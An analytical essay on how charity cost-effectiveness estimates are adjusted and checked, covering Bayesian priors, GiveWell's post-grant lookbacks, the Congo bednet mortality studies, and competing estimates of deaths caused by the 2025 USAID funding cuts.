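In statistics, what someone believes before seeing an estimate is called a prior. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives an average of the two, weighted by how precise each is:

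adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ σ₀² + estimate ÷ σₑ²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₀² + 1 ÷ σₑ²).

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior and σₑ is that of the error. Suppose a donor thinks that health programmes save 4 lives per $100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Careful research suggests that programme A saves 20 lives per $100,000, with an error of 4. A rough calculation suggests that programme B saves 50, with an error of 20. The adjusted estimates are

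A: (4/16 + 20/16) ÷ (1/16 + 1/16) = 12 lives,

B: (4/16 + 50/400) ÷ (1/16 + 1/400) ≈ 5.8 lives.

The donor should therefore choose A, although B looked two and a half times as good. Halving B's estimate as a precaution would still have left it ahead of A.

Karnofsky's most extreme case is an estimate whose error is as large as the estimate. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X with an error of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. On these assumptions, an enormous claim made without evidence deserves less attention than a modest one.

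He applied the same reasoning to a drowning child. Suppose a passer-by can save the child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 for medical research would save two lives. Taken literally, the estimates favour walking past. After the adjustment they probably don't, because the passer-by can see that the child will drown and has almost no evidence about the research. This is a reason, separate from sympathy or fairness, to help an identified person, but it gets weaker as the evidence for a statistical programme improves.

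Choosing between many programmes makes the adjustment more important. Suppose ten programmes all save exactly 20 lives per $100,000, and a researcher estimates each with an independent error of 5. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be nearly 28. A donor who picks that programme will expect to save a life for about $3,600 but actually pay $5,000, even though the researcher's method is unbiased. Economists call this the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's proposal as one of the existing responses to the curse, though it notes that his post doesn't mention the curse directly.

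In the comments below Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior. But he thought Karnofsky had confused whether to maximise expected value with how to calculate it, since a correct calculation would already include the adjustment. Ord also objected that the normal distribution is wrong for some of these cases. It gives very large effects almost no probability, so it reduces high estimates sharply. If a few programmes are a hundred times as good as most others, a prior that allows for them would reduce a high estimate less. Karnofsky answered that most of his argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

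Another commenter, David Barry, showed that the estimated cost of saving a life can depend heavily on the spread of the prior. He started with a published estimate of about $100 per life for treating a parasitic disease, and assumed this was among the best 5% of results. If the middle 95% of charities working on the disease differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost is about $4,500. Barry had no data to show which spread was right, and he later added that he had neglected the error in the $100 estimate.

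The same problem affects the choice between programmes A and B. If the donor's prior has a standard deviation of 16 instead of 4, the adjusted estimates are about 19 lives for A and 22 for B, so B becomes the better choice. Karnofsky concluded from such difficulties that people can rarely make the adjustment with an explicit formula, and should rely partly on judgement and favour programmes with strong evidence. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, agreed. He compared explicit expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice.

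The best reply to this seems to come from a commenter called Jonah S., who argued that the most effective programmes may be many times as good as ordinary ones, and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences. Most people feel much the same about a programme that saves one child in 100 and a programme that saves one in 10,000. They need a calculation to notice that the first is a hundred times as effective, even if they then distrust the exact result.

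GiveWell has sometimes made this adjustment explicitly. For example, it reduced the result of the New Incentives trial by 4%. Its staff had predicted a rise of 16 percentage points, and they gave that prediction a weight of 20% and the trial's adjusted result 80%. In the formula above, those weights would be correct if the variance of the prior were four times that of the trial's error. GiveWell chose the weights by judgement, but they make little difference here because the prediction and the result were close. They matter much more when a calculation gives a surprising answer that is not based on a trial.

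### When a rough number is good enough

A rough estimate is enough to make a decision if the decision would be the same anywhere in the plausible range. GiveWell compares each programme with a benchmark based on giving cash to very poor people, and generally funds programmes that it thinks do several times as much good per dollar. In March 2025 its threshold for top charities was 8 times the benchmark, and it estimated the vaccination programme in Bauchi at 22 times. If any one of the main inputs were at the pessimistic end of its range, the estimate would still be at least 11 times the benchmark, so the programme would still meet the threshold.

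The vaccination programme would score only about 5 if 90% of children would be vaccinated anyway and the risk of death and the effect of the vaccines were also at the low ends of their ranges. In Chad, a single input is enough to change the conclusion. The malaria medicine programme there scored 16, but it would score 5 if the risk of death were 0.1%. GiveWell could still reasonably make the grant, because the risk might also be much higher than expected, in which case the score would be 28. But the estimate doesn't justify confidence that this grant is better than one that scores 12.

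Errors that affect two programmes similarly matter less when donors compare them. If GiveWell overestimates malaria deaths in a country by half, it will also overestimate the benefits of both nets and malaria medicine there, so the choice between them stays about the same. The error would still distort comparisons with vitamin A, which mainly prevents deaths from other diseases.

Other errors are too large for any margin of safety to cover. In 2011, GiveWell checked a published cost-effectiveness figure for treating children with intestinal worms and found that mistakes had thrown it off by a factor of about 100. Since then, it has done its own analysis of every programme it considers. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has separately modelled some of the same grants, and in 2025 its estimates were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's. This agreement makes a large arithmetical error unlikely,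 but it is weaker evidence that the inputs are right, because the two teams may well take them from the same trials and disease estimates.

GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns people not to take them literally. It uses them mainly to find large differences between programmes and to make its staff think through what could go wrong. When two programmes have similar estimates, it relies heavily on other factors, such as the charity's track record. As of May 2026, its threshold for funding was 6 times the benchmark.

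Even so, a lot of money depends on these calculations. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Because the money is spread over many grants, an estimate that is too high in Chad may offset one that is too low in Togo. Errors that all the estimates share don't cancel out in this way. If the main source of data on causes of death attributes too many deaths to malaria in every country, GiveWell will overestimate the lives saved by every malaria grant it makes.

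## Checking the estimates after the money is spent

The estimates in the last section are forecasts. Once a charity has spent the money, reviewers can check whether it delivered what it promised, whether people used what they received, and whether fewer of them died.

A charity that distributes nets can count deliveries fairly easily from its invoices and lists of households. Checking whether children sleep under the nets is harder, because someone has to visit them at home. Checking whether fewer children died is harder still, because someone has to record deaths among a great many children and find a fair comparison.

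GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* introduces lookbacks, the reviews that GiveWell usually carries out two or three years after making a grant. Most lookbacks check only delivery and use. GiveWell then puts the updated numbers into its model to produce a new estimate of deaths averted. The result is still an estimate rather than a count, and GiveWell acknowledges that it can't know for certain how many lives a grant saved.

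### Vaccinations at half the price

GiveWell expected its first $17 million grant to New Incentives, the charity that pays Nigerian parents to have their babies vaccinated, to avert about 4,300 deaths. It now estimates 7,900, mainly because the programme cost about $20 for each child enrolled instead of $40, so the same money reached about twice as many children.

GiveWell attributes the lower cost to the programme's larger scale, the charity's efforts to save money, and a fall in the value of the Nigerian naira, so each dollar bought more. It has not worked out how much each contributed. The saving could disappear if it came mostly from the naira's fall.

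The cost per child is the best-supported part of the new estimate, because the charity records what it spends and which children it enrols. But GiveWell thinks that in about 11% of enrolments in 2023, someone enrolled the same child again to collect more money.

It is less clear how much good the programme did for each child. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on New Incentives still uses the estimate of the rise in vaccination from the trial that ended in 2020. Monitoring shows that 89% of enrolled babies get their third dose of the five-disease vaccine, the same share as in the trial, which suggests that the programme has stayed about as good as it was then. But the share would be the same even if all those babies would have been vaccinated without the programme. GiveWell had no data from similar areas without the programme, so it could not separate the effect of the payments from the general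 rise in vaccination across northern Nigeria.

Some of the monitoring was less encouraging. On about 11% of payment days, clinics ran out of a vaccine that the payments were meant to encourage, compared with 6% during the trial. Inflation had also cut the real value of the payments to 77% of its level in the trial, which could make parents less responsive to them. GiveWell judged only 8 of its 21 forecasts about the programme accurate.

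In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Alex Cohen, whose team runs the lookbacks, recalls that the original estimate for New Incentives was close to the funding threshold and that staff were unsure whether to make the grant. An estimate that can be wrong by a factor of two is a poor basis for rejecting a programme that scores 8 when the threshold is 10.

### How 27,000 became 45,000

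On 9 July 2025, GiveWell published an estimate that all its funding for New Incentives, about $120 million, had averted or would avert around 27,000 deaths. On 21 July it found a mistake in how it had calculated the cost per death averted, and it later raised the estimate to about 45,000 deaths.

The extra 18,000 deaths averted came from correcting the mistake, not from anything that happened in Nigeria during those twelve days. The correction added almost twice as many as the fall in cost, which was the review's main finding. In the original version, GiveWell had calculated that the total would have been 17,000 if the cost per child had stayed at its 2020 level, so the fall in cost had added 10,000.

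GiveWell had no independent measure of deaths that might have made an estimate 40% too low look suspicious, so only somebody who rechecked the calculation could notice the error. GiveWell also decided that the total was misleading because it included money the charity had not yet spent and infants it had not yet enrolled, so the corrected review concentrates on the first $17 million.

### Eleven million capsules

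In 2021 GiveWell made a $7.5 million grant for Helen Keller Intl to expand its vitamin A campaigns into new Nigerian states. Over the first two years, the charity spent $5.5 million and delivered about 11 million capsules, as many as GiveWell had expected. GiveWell nevertheless cut its estimate of the deaths averted from 2,200 to 450.

Most of the change came from two inputs, neither of which depended on how well the charity did its work. GiveWell had assumed that 25% of young Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A, and it now puts the figure at 10% to 18% in the states that the grant covered. It had also assumed that only 5% of children would get the vitamin without the charity's support, and it now thinks about 45% would. The new figures for deficiency and disease made the programme about 60% less cost-effective, and the new figure for coverage reduced this by a further 40% or so.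 That leaves

0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24,

or about a quarter of the original estimate, and smaller changes account for the rest.

The new inputs are better than the old ones, but they aren't measurements of what happened to these children. The 5% was a rough guess that GiveWell had used wherever Helen Keller worked. The 45% is based on data from other Nigerian states. The deficiency rate comes from the 2021 Nigerian survey whose two blood markers gave such different results. If GiveWell had kept its old deficiency rate, its 2024 model would have rated the programme in Nigeria as a whole at 16 times its benchmark instead of 9. So the figure of 450 could easily change again. By 2026, GiveWell rated its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times the benchmark, about what it had originally expected in Nigeria, partly because it now chooses locations more carefully.

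Even the delivery of the capsules was in some doubt. Surveys reported high coverage, but GiveWell understands that the people handing out capsules knew in advance which rounds the surveyors would check.

Helen Keller left two states, Akwa Ibom and Ekiti, shortly after starting work there because GiveWell's new estimates for them were below its threshold. The charity says both states immediately reported that fewer children were getting vitamin A. GiveWell has not verified this, but if true, it is some evidence of what happens without the programme.

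### Full tanks and untreated water

A charity can also deliver everything it promised and still be badly wrong about whether people use it. Evidence Action, an American charity, installs chlorine tanks beside wells and springs in rural Africa. People turn a valve to add a dose to a container before filling it with water. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million for these dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi.

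GiveWell's *Lookback* on the chlorine dispensers reports that Evidence Action was running about 53,000 of them by the end of 2023, slightly more than planned. From its monitoring, the charity estimated that 56% of households were using the chlorine, compared with a forecast of 55%.

But researchers studying water treatment in Kenya for another project found much less use of chlorine in villages where the programme operated. Evidence Action then arranged a full census of 69 Kenyan villages and estimated that about 40% fewer people used the dispensers than its monitoring had suggested. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* reports that an independent survey in Uganda and Malawi found a larger gap, with about 70% fewer people having detectable chlorine in their water than monitoring had indicated. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* puts the number of users at about a third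 of the earlier estimate, though its rounded figures of 2 million instead of 5 million give two fifths.

Evidence Action's monitoring was biased in several ways. The volunteers who promoted the dispensers also listed the households for its staff to visit, and households that didn't use chlorine tended to be missing. The staff who tested the water worked alongside the people running the programme. They matched the colour of a sample to a colour wheel, and their reading could depend on the light and probably on what they hoped to see. None of these biases had to be large to distort the count badly, because they multiply. Three biases that each inflated the count by 45% would together triple it.

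To check its data, Evidence Action had supervisors telephone some of the households and analysts look at the location and time of each visit. These checks could show that a visit had taken place, but not that staff had chosen the right household or read the test correctly.

It is still not entirely clear why so few people used the chlorine. About 30% of the dispensers in the survey were empty, but many people didn't use the full ones either. Over the years, people may find it hard to keep remembering to turn a valve every time they fetch water.

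In its September 2025 lookback, GiveWell lowered the estimate of deaths averted in 2022 and 2023 from 2,300 to 1,900. It did not yet have the results from Uganda and Malawi and guessed that use there was 25% lower than the monitoring showed. If use was a third of what GiveWell expected in all three countries, and deaths averted were proportional to use, the figure would be closer to 800. That figure would still be calculated rather than observed, because GiveWell takes the effect of chlorine on deaths from trials elsewhere. Evidence Action is now closing its dispensers in Malawi and nearly half of those in Uganda, so hundreds of thousands of people who do use them will lose access.

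### Other medicines as a comparison

In Tanzania, GiveWell used medicines that its grants did not target as a comparison. Its *Lookback* (2025) describes three grants, totalling about $13 million, that GiveWell recommended between 2016 and 2022. Results for Development, a nonprofit, used the money to help the government keep health facilities supplied with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for childhood pneumonia.

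GiveWell reports that the availability of amoxicillin rose from about 50% in 2017 to about 90% in 2022. But the government had asked for help because it already wanted to improve the supply, so it might have done so without the grants. Adam Salisbury, who led the review, therefore compared amoxicillin with benzylpenicillin (another antibiotic), paracetamol, and the zinc and rehydration salts used for diarrhoea. Their availability also rose, but more slowly.

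Economists call this method "difference in differences". Suppose the other medicines had risen from 50% to 70%. If amoxicillin would have risen by the same 20 percentage points without the grants, to 70%, then the grants caused only the other 20 of the 40 points.

The comparison would overstate the grants' effect if Tanzanian officials were particularly keen to improve the supply of amoxicillin, because its supply would then have risen faster than that of the other medicines anyway. It would understate the effect if the grants also improved the supply of the other medicines. This may have happened, since officials told Salisbury that Results for Development had also helped them forecast the demand for mosquito nets and HIV drugs.

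Salisbury went to Tanzania to ask what the organisation had done. Its staff thought the government had been underestimating how much amoxicillin it needed, and they rebuilt the forecasting model. A ministry official confirmed this. This account of how the grants increased the supply is plausible, although officials who want more help have some reason to praise the organisation.

All of this evidence is about whether amoxicillin was in stock. As Results for Development's *Reducing Child Mortality in Tanzania by Increasing Access to Pediatric Pneumonia Treatment* points out, amoxicillin prevents deaths only if health workers recognise pneumonia and prescribe the drug correctly, and in 2016 there were no robust data on how often they did.

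### Looking for the missing deaths in Congo

Researchers can use the same method to look for an effect on deaths when a programme reaches different places at different times. Between 2009 and 2013, the Democratic Republic of Congo distributed mosquito nets in its eleven provinces, a few provinces at a time. Dolan, BenYishay and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of an insecticide treated bednet campaign on all-cause child mortality*, used the staggered dates as a natural experiment.

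The data came from the Demographic and Health Surveys, large household surveys in which interviewers ask women when each of their children was born and whether the child is still alive. The Congolese surveys of 2007 and 2013–14 provided records of 52,656 children.

Suppose that one province gets nets in 2010, and that 10% of children born there shortly before the campaign die before they are five, compared with 7% of those born shortly after. In a second province, which is still waiting for nets, the share falls from 11% to 10% over the same period. The second province's fall of 1 percentage point shows how much of the first province's 3-point fall would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the nets is 2 points. Because the method compares changes instead of levels, the two provinces can start with different death rates.

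This works only if, without the nets, deaths in the first province would have changed by as much as in the second. Dolan and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly by letting each province follow its own steady trend. They also found no significant sign that deaths were already falling faster in a province just before its campaign.

A bigger worry is that something else, such as a new clinic programme, may have reached the same provinces at the same time as the nets. The method would then credit its effect to the nets. Dolan and colleagues found that the use of malaria drugs and treatment for fever had not risen along with the use of nets, which is reassuring, but they could not rule out every other programme. They therefore interpret their result as the effect of the campaign together with whatever came with it. They counted every child in a province as treated once the campaign had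 started there, including children who never got a net.

Among all rural children, they found no clear effect on deaths. The estimate was an increase of 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from a 2.8-point fall to a 4.4-point rise. They then looked only at the half of rural children who lived where climate and local mosquitoes most favour malaria. Among these children, the campaign cut the risk of dying before age five by 3.7 points (interval 1.3 to 6.0), or 41%.

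The two results are consistent. If deaths fell by 3.7 points in one half and not at all in the other, the average fall would be about 1.9 points, which is inside the first interval. It also makes sense that nets would help most where malaria is most common.

But 41% is surprisingly large, given that the randomised trials of nets found a reduction of 17%. Dolan and colleagues cite an estimate that malaria causes 40% of child deaths in Congo, so unless the share was much higher in these areas, the campaign would have had to prevent nearly all malaria deaths. Some of the 41% is therefore probably due to chance. A different version of their statistical model gives 2.6 points instead of 3.7, and the lower end of their main interval, 1.3 points, is a reduction of about 14%. The interval may also be too narrow. Children in the same province share a campaign date and many other conditions, so thousands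 of children from only eleven provinces provide less information than the same number spread across more provinces would.

### An interval that includes zero

GiveWell repeated the analysis in 2026 with a survey from 2023–24. Congo had 26 provinces by then, so the researchers had more campaign dates to compare. Steven Brownstone, who did most of the analysis, explained the idea on GiveWell's podcast by describing two children in the same village, one born shortly before a campaign and one shortly after. Parents don't plan births around the campaigns, and even the people who fund the nets can't predict the dates well.

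Congo suits this method because most of its nets come from campaigns and wear out quickly. Just after a campaign, more than 80% of infants sleep under a net, according to GiveWell. About 50% do after two years, and about 20% after three. A baby born just before the next campaign therefore begins life with much less protection than one born just after it. The contrast would be weaker in countries where more families buy nets or get them from clinics.

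GiveWell looked at the same kind of rural, high-malaria areas as Dolan and colleagues. Mortality was 1.3 percentage points (16%) lower among children born in the year after a campaign, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3. The p-value is 0.107, which means that if the nets had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time. The result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

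The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with the nets having had no effect on deaths, but they are about equally compatible with a fall of 2.5 points, nearly twice the estimate. The trials had already given good reason to think that nets save children's lives, and a result like this does not weaken that evidence.

A second test combined all the groups of children born after a campaign and had a p-value of 0.021, which is stronger evidence that something changed when the nets arrived. However, a joint test like this only checks whether the groups differ from the earlier children at all, not by how much, and its p-value can be low even if some of the groups did no better.

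The survey's estimate of a 16% fall in deaths is close to what GiveWell's model predicts, but it is too imprecise to test the model well. The model predicts that nets cut malaria deaths by 28% in the first year. Malaria may account for up to half of all child deaths in these areas, so the predicted fall in deaths from all causes is at most about 14%. The survey's interval runs from a 35% reduction in deaths to a 4% increase, so a true reduction of 5% or 30% would also have been consistent with it.

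The wide interval also shows how hard it is to detect an effect of this size. The estimate's standard error is about 0.8 points. If nets cut deaths by 14%, or about 1.1 points, a study this precise would find a statistically significant effect only about 30% of the time. Raising that chance to the usual 80% would take nearly four times as much data. Even this national survey, in a country with some of the worst malaria in the world, would probably miss an effect as large as the one GiveWell expects.

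GiveWell has sometimes sounded more certain than this. In April 2026 Brownstone reported a 27% lower risk of death from any cause, using a different model of the same survey. The interval he gave, 8% to 32%, is oddly lopsided, so one of the numbers may have been a slip. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* summarises the finding as a reduction of "around a quarter". In August GiveWell wrote in its article on the Congo grant that campaigns "significantly reduced" malaria infections and also reduced child deaths, but gave the p-value of 0.107 only in a footnote. The 16% figure is safer because it is close to the result of the trials, whereas a 27% fall in deaths from all causes would be almost twice what GiveWell's own model allows.

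The 2019 and 2026 estimates, 3.7 and 1.3 points, are both imprecise. If the true effect had been the same in both periods, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat its analysis and was still reviewing the results in August.

It also paid for interviews about the campaigns in five provinces, and asked the interviewers to look for problems. They heard about people who had tied nets into ropes to hold log rafts together, and about a family who got extra nets because their daughter was going out with the distributor. They also heard of a distributor who walked 40 kilometres into the forest to take nets to a religious group that rejects Western medicine. Brownstone thinks a review based on the interviews alone would have been much more negative. Interviews like these are useful for learning how a campaign can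 go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

### What household surveys make possible

Neither of these studies could have been done without the Demographic and Health Surveys. In many poor countries, most young children who die never appear in an official register, so researchers rely on what mothers tell interviewers. But some mothers misremember dates, so researchers can misjudge whether a child was born before or after a campaign, and the surveys usually miss children whose mothers have died.

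The alternatives are not obviously better. GiveWell compares three estimates of the share of Congolese children who die before age five: 6.8% from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, 9.0% from the United Nations and 9.3% from the 2023–24 survey. The gap between the highest and the lowest is 2.5 percentage points, almost twice the effect that GiveWell was trying to detect. The first two estimates also come from models that depend partly on household surveys.

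The same surveys record whether children sleep under nets and which vaccinations they have had, so one national survey can test assumptions about several charities. Its interviewers don't work for any of those charities. GiveWell planned to use Nigeria's 2023–24 survey to check whether vaccination had risen as much as it predicted in the states where New Incentives works.

The United States paid for most of this programme through its Agency for International Development until early 2025, when the government ended the funding and work on surveys in many countries stopped. Interim funding from the Gates Foundation later allowed some of the surveys to continue. Interviewers in Congo had already finished their survey, so GiveWell could still use it.

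GiveWell's $276 million grant for Congo will pay for net campaigns from 2027 to 2029, and measuring their effect on deaths in the same way would require another national survey around 2030. The Against Malaria Foundation expects to spend $9 million on about 124 surveys to check whether the nets reach households, hang properly and stay usable, but these surveys are not designed to measure deaths. If nobody pays for the national survey, GiveWell may learn how many Congolese children slept under the nets, but it will have to rely on its model to estimate how many of them would otherwise have died.

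## Named deaths and projected deaths: the United States aid cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the United States stopped funding many of the household surveys that record child deaths, and many of the clinics, medicines and food programmes that were preventing such deaths. When a patient dies after a health programme stops, the family knows who died, but nobody can observe whether the programme would have kept that patient alive.

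*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, Ferreira de Sales and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of the cuts to 20 January, when President Donald Trump suspended foreign aid programmes other than emergency food and military aid. On 10 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The agency formally closed on 1 July, as the American broadcaster NPR reported that day.

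Funding fell by less than 83%. In the financial year that ended in September 2025, new American commitments to global health fell 33% from the year before, and those to humanitarian and food aid fell 58%, according to the Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank in Washington. These figures include money that other departments handle, and the government reversed some cancellations.

### What officials denied

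At a congressional hearing on 21 May 2025, Representative Brad Sherman asked Rubio whether anyone in the world had died because of what Elon Musk did. Musk had overseen the agency's shutdown as head of the government's cost-cutting department. Rubio had said "No one has died because of USAID" when Sherman interrupted him, according to the transcript in NPR's *Aid groups say USAID cuts are already having deadly consequences* (2025). Later that day Rubio told lawmakers that "no children are dying on my watch", according to Devex's *Rubio*.

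According to NPR's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (2026), Musk wrote in June 2026 that deaths in Africa had gone down after the cuts, and that people who spoke of millions of deaths could not cite "a single name".

Rubio's answer to Sherman covered everyone in the world, so a single death would refute it. His remark about children was narrower and in the present tense. Musk's challenge was about what his critics could prove, and they might have failed it even if a great many people had died.

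### Six children

Journalists found the names of some children who died after the cuts. NPR looked for children whose deaths had a strong connection to the cuts, and interviewed a parent and a health worker about each child.

Ibrahim Garba, an eight-year-old in central Nigeria, caught typhoid in early 2025. A clinic gave him free antibiotics, and its staff told the family that USAID was paying. He felt better and didn't finish the course. When the fever came back, the drugs were no longer free and his parents couldn't afford them. He died four days later. He might have lived if he had finished the first course, but that doesn't rule out the cuts as a cause, because a death can have several causes and removing any one of them might have prevented it. The antibiotics had worked once and his family went back for more, so he would quite probably have survived if the drugs had still been free.

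Abdullahi Ibrahim, a ten-year-old in northern Nigeria, died of an asthma attack after a clinic told his father that it now charged for the medicine. A nurse confirmed that USAID had stopped supplying it free, though she was not on duty that day. Severe asthma attacks sometimes kill patients who do get treatment, so it is less certain that the aid cuts caused his death.

The link to the aid cuts is weakest for Purity Wamboi, a 16-year-old in Nairobi. A medical centre mistook her tuberculosis for pneumonia, and the disease had destroyed part of her lungs by the time an X-ray revealed the mistake. A family friend who works as a community health promoter told NPR that USAID had paid many of her colleagues, who might have detected the illness on a home visit. But one of them would have had to visit in the few weeks before the X-ray and suspect tuberculosis when trained medical staff had not. Purity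 also didn't want to take all her pills once she had them.

Michigan Public (2025) carried the story of Babagana, a Nigerian boy with sickle cell disease. His mother took him to an American-funded clinic, but a stop-work order had closed it. He died in early February 2025. In *Rubio dead wrong that end of USAID hasn't cost lives*, the columnist Nicholas Kristof named Evan, aged five, and Achol Deng, aged eight, who died after losing access to their HIV medicine.

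With HIV treatment, it is unusually easy to guess what would have happened if the aid had continued. Patients take pills every day, so the interruption has a date, and untreated HIV eventually kills nearly everyone who has it. The main doubt is about timing. The virus usually takes months or years to kill, so a child who died within weeks of losing treatment was probably already ill.

### The chance that aid would have prevented a death

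If we know the risk of death with and without a treatment, we can estimate the chance that losing it caused a particular death. The malaria medicine in the earlier example halves a child's risk of death, so half of the children who die after losing it would have died anyway. Each death therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of being due to the loss. A child who takes the medicine and survives has only about a 1 in 399 chance of having been saved by it.

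In general, if p₀ is the risk without the treatment, p₁ is the risk with it, and the treatment harms nobody, the chance is

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀.

This is the proportional reduction in risk. For a child who dies after losing a mosquito net, it is about 17%, based on the old trials. If 10% of patients with advanced HIV died within a year without drugs and 1% died with them, it would be 90%.

The answer also depends on whether the patient would have received the treatment if the aid had continued. Suppose a government cancels a measles campaign that would have reached 60% of unvaccinated children, with a vaccine that prevents 90% of measles deaths. An unvaccinated child who later dies of measles has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance of being a victim of the cancellation. But she may not catch measles for three years, and her parents may never have heard of the campaign, so anyone is unlikely to think of giving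 her name to a journalist. Named cases will therefore overrepresent patients who lost a medicine relative to those who missed a vaccine.

The six cases are still strong evidence against Rubio's answer to Sherman. If each death independently had only a 1 in 3 chance of being due to the cuts, the chance that the cuts caused none of them would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. If each death had a 1 in 2 chance of being due to the cuts, the chance that they caused none would be under 2%. For the two children with HIV, the chance that the cuts caused their deaths was probably higher than 1 in 2.

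Someone could also have rejected Rubio's claim without knowing a single name. The Center for Global Development estimates that cancelled USAID awards had supported 2.3 million people on HIV drugs. It is very hard to believe that none of them died because their treatment was interrupted, and if one in a thousand did, that would be 2,300 deaths.

But the six names are almost no help in estimating the total, because journalists could have found them whether the cuts had killed a thousand people or a million.

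### From lost dollars to lost lives

Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used the simplest method, multiplying the fall in spending by the lives that American aid saves per dollar. They assumed one life saved for every $3,457 of health aid and one for every $17,837 of humanitarian and food aid. Compared with 2024, spending in the 2025 financial year was $3.1 billion lower for health and $1.9 billion lower for humanitarian and food aid, which gives about 900,000 and 109,000 deaths respectively, or roughly a million in total. Using 2023 as the baseline roughly halves the estimate, to about 510,000, because spending was only $0.8 billion lower for health, though it was $4.5 billion lower for humanitarian and food aid.

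Their estimate leaves out any money that other donors or governments provided instead. They also assume that each dollar cut was as effective as the average dollar, which is too pessimistic if officials protected the most useful programmes. Kenny and Sandefur think officials did so to some extent, but point out that some of the remaining money went on closing the agency rather than on aid. They say that without direct data on aid deliveries, any estimate of lives lost will "remain guesswork".

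Brooke Nichols, a health economist at Boston University, runs a tally called Impact Counter, which starts from interrupted services instead of dollars. According to its *Methodology*, the estimate for adults with HIV came from earlier research that predicted 679,000 deaths within a year if all HIV services in sub-Saharan Africa stopped for six months. Nichols halved that figure to represent a three-month pause, while acknowledging that the result might be too high. For tuberculosis, Impact Counter uses an established model of how the disease spreads.

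By mid-April 2025 the tally was about 193,000 deaths, an average of 103 an hour. At that rate it rises by nearly 2,500 a day, whether or not anyone has reported a death. In July 2026 Nichols told NPR that more than 700,000 people had died over one year, including more than half a million children.

Cavalcanti and colleagues published the largest estimate, in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They used data from 133 countries for 2001 to 2021 and sorted each country's years into four bands by USAID spending per person. After adjusting for income, sanitation and other factors, they found that death rates were 15% lower in the top band ($7.10 or more) than in the bottom band (less than $2). From this they calculated that USAID had prevented 91.8 million deaths over the 21 years.

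They then compared a future in which USAID funding stays at its 2023 level with one in which it falls by 83% in 2025 and to zero from 2026. The second future has 1.8 million more deaths in 2025 and about 2.5 million more in each later year, for a total of 14.1 million by 2030 (uncertainty interval 8.5 to 19.7 million). Nothing else differs, so no other funder replaces any of the money. In the paper, they call this a "worst-case scenario", but a press release from UCLA, where one of them works, described the projections as the most probable scenario.

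Asterisk's *The Mortality Impacts of USAID Cuts* combined separate forecasts for five kinds of programme.

| Estimate | Deaths | Period | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | 14.1 million | 2025–2030 | USAID funding and death rates in 133 countries |
| Center for Global Development | 0.5–1.0 million | 2025 financial year | Dollars cut and lives saved per dollar |
| Nichols's tally | over 0.7 million | One year | Models of interrupted services |
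| Asterisk | 0.48–1.14 million | One year | Forecasts for five kinds of programme |

The last three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. *Did Elon Musk Kill Millions?*, by Heretical Insights, argues that the main estimates are all models rather than independent observations. If researchers have overestimated how many lives HIV programmes save, several of these totals will be too high.

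### Is the Lancet estimate plausible?

In Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026), Aaron Brown compares the 91.8 million lives USAID is estimated to have saved with the effect of the worldwide fall in death rates. If the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, about 79 million more people would have died by 2021, so USAID would have saved more people than all causes of the fall combined. Brown accepts that the population was ageing. If death rates at each age had stayed at their 2001 levels, there would have been 160 million more deaths, and USAID would account for 58% of the difference.

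Neither figure is a strict upper limit. Without aid, death rates might have risen, since HIV was spreading in 2001 and few patients in Africa had treatment. Several contributors can also truthfully claim to have saved the same life, such as a charity that buys nets and the government that delivers them. But it is hard to believe that one agency, which spent less than $3 per person a year in the average country, had such a large share in the world's progress.

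Brown also objects that the study shows only a correlation. USAID funding per person roughly doubled while death rates fell, but many other things that could have saved lives increased too. The study compares each country with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between countries but not improvements that coincided with more aid. Researchers can deal with these by adjusting for whatever changed everywhere in a given year. The paper's methods section describes such adjustments only for a few crisis years, although its discussion section refers to adjusting for every year.

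The way countries are sorted into funding bands seems to affect the result. The blog post *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* describes a simplified version of the analysis, in which death rates were about 14% lower in the top band. Sorting countries separately for each year, so that a worldwide rise in funding could not move them up, reduced the difference to 6%, which was no longer statistically significant. A commenter objected that the simplified version leaves out the study's other adjustments, so its failure to find an effect proves little. Cavalcanti and colleagues also found no significant link between USAID funding and deaths from injuries, as expected if the model were measuring the effects of aid instead of general progress.

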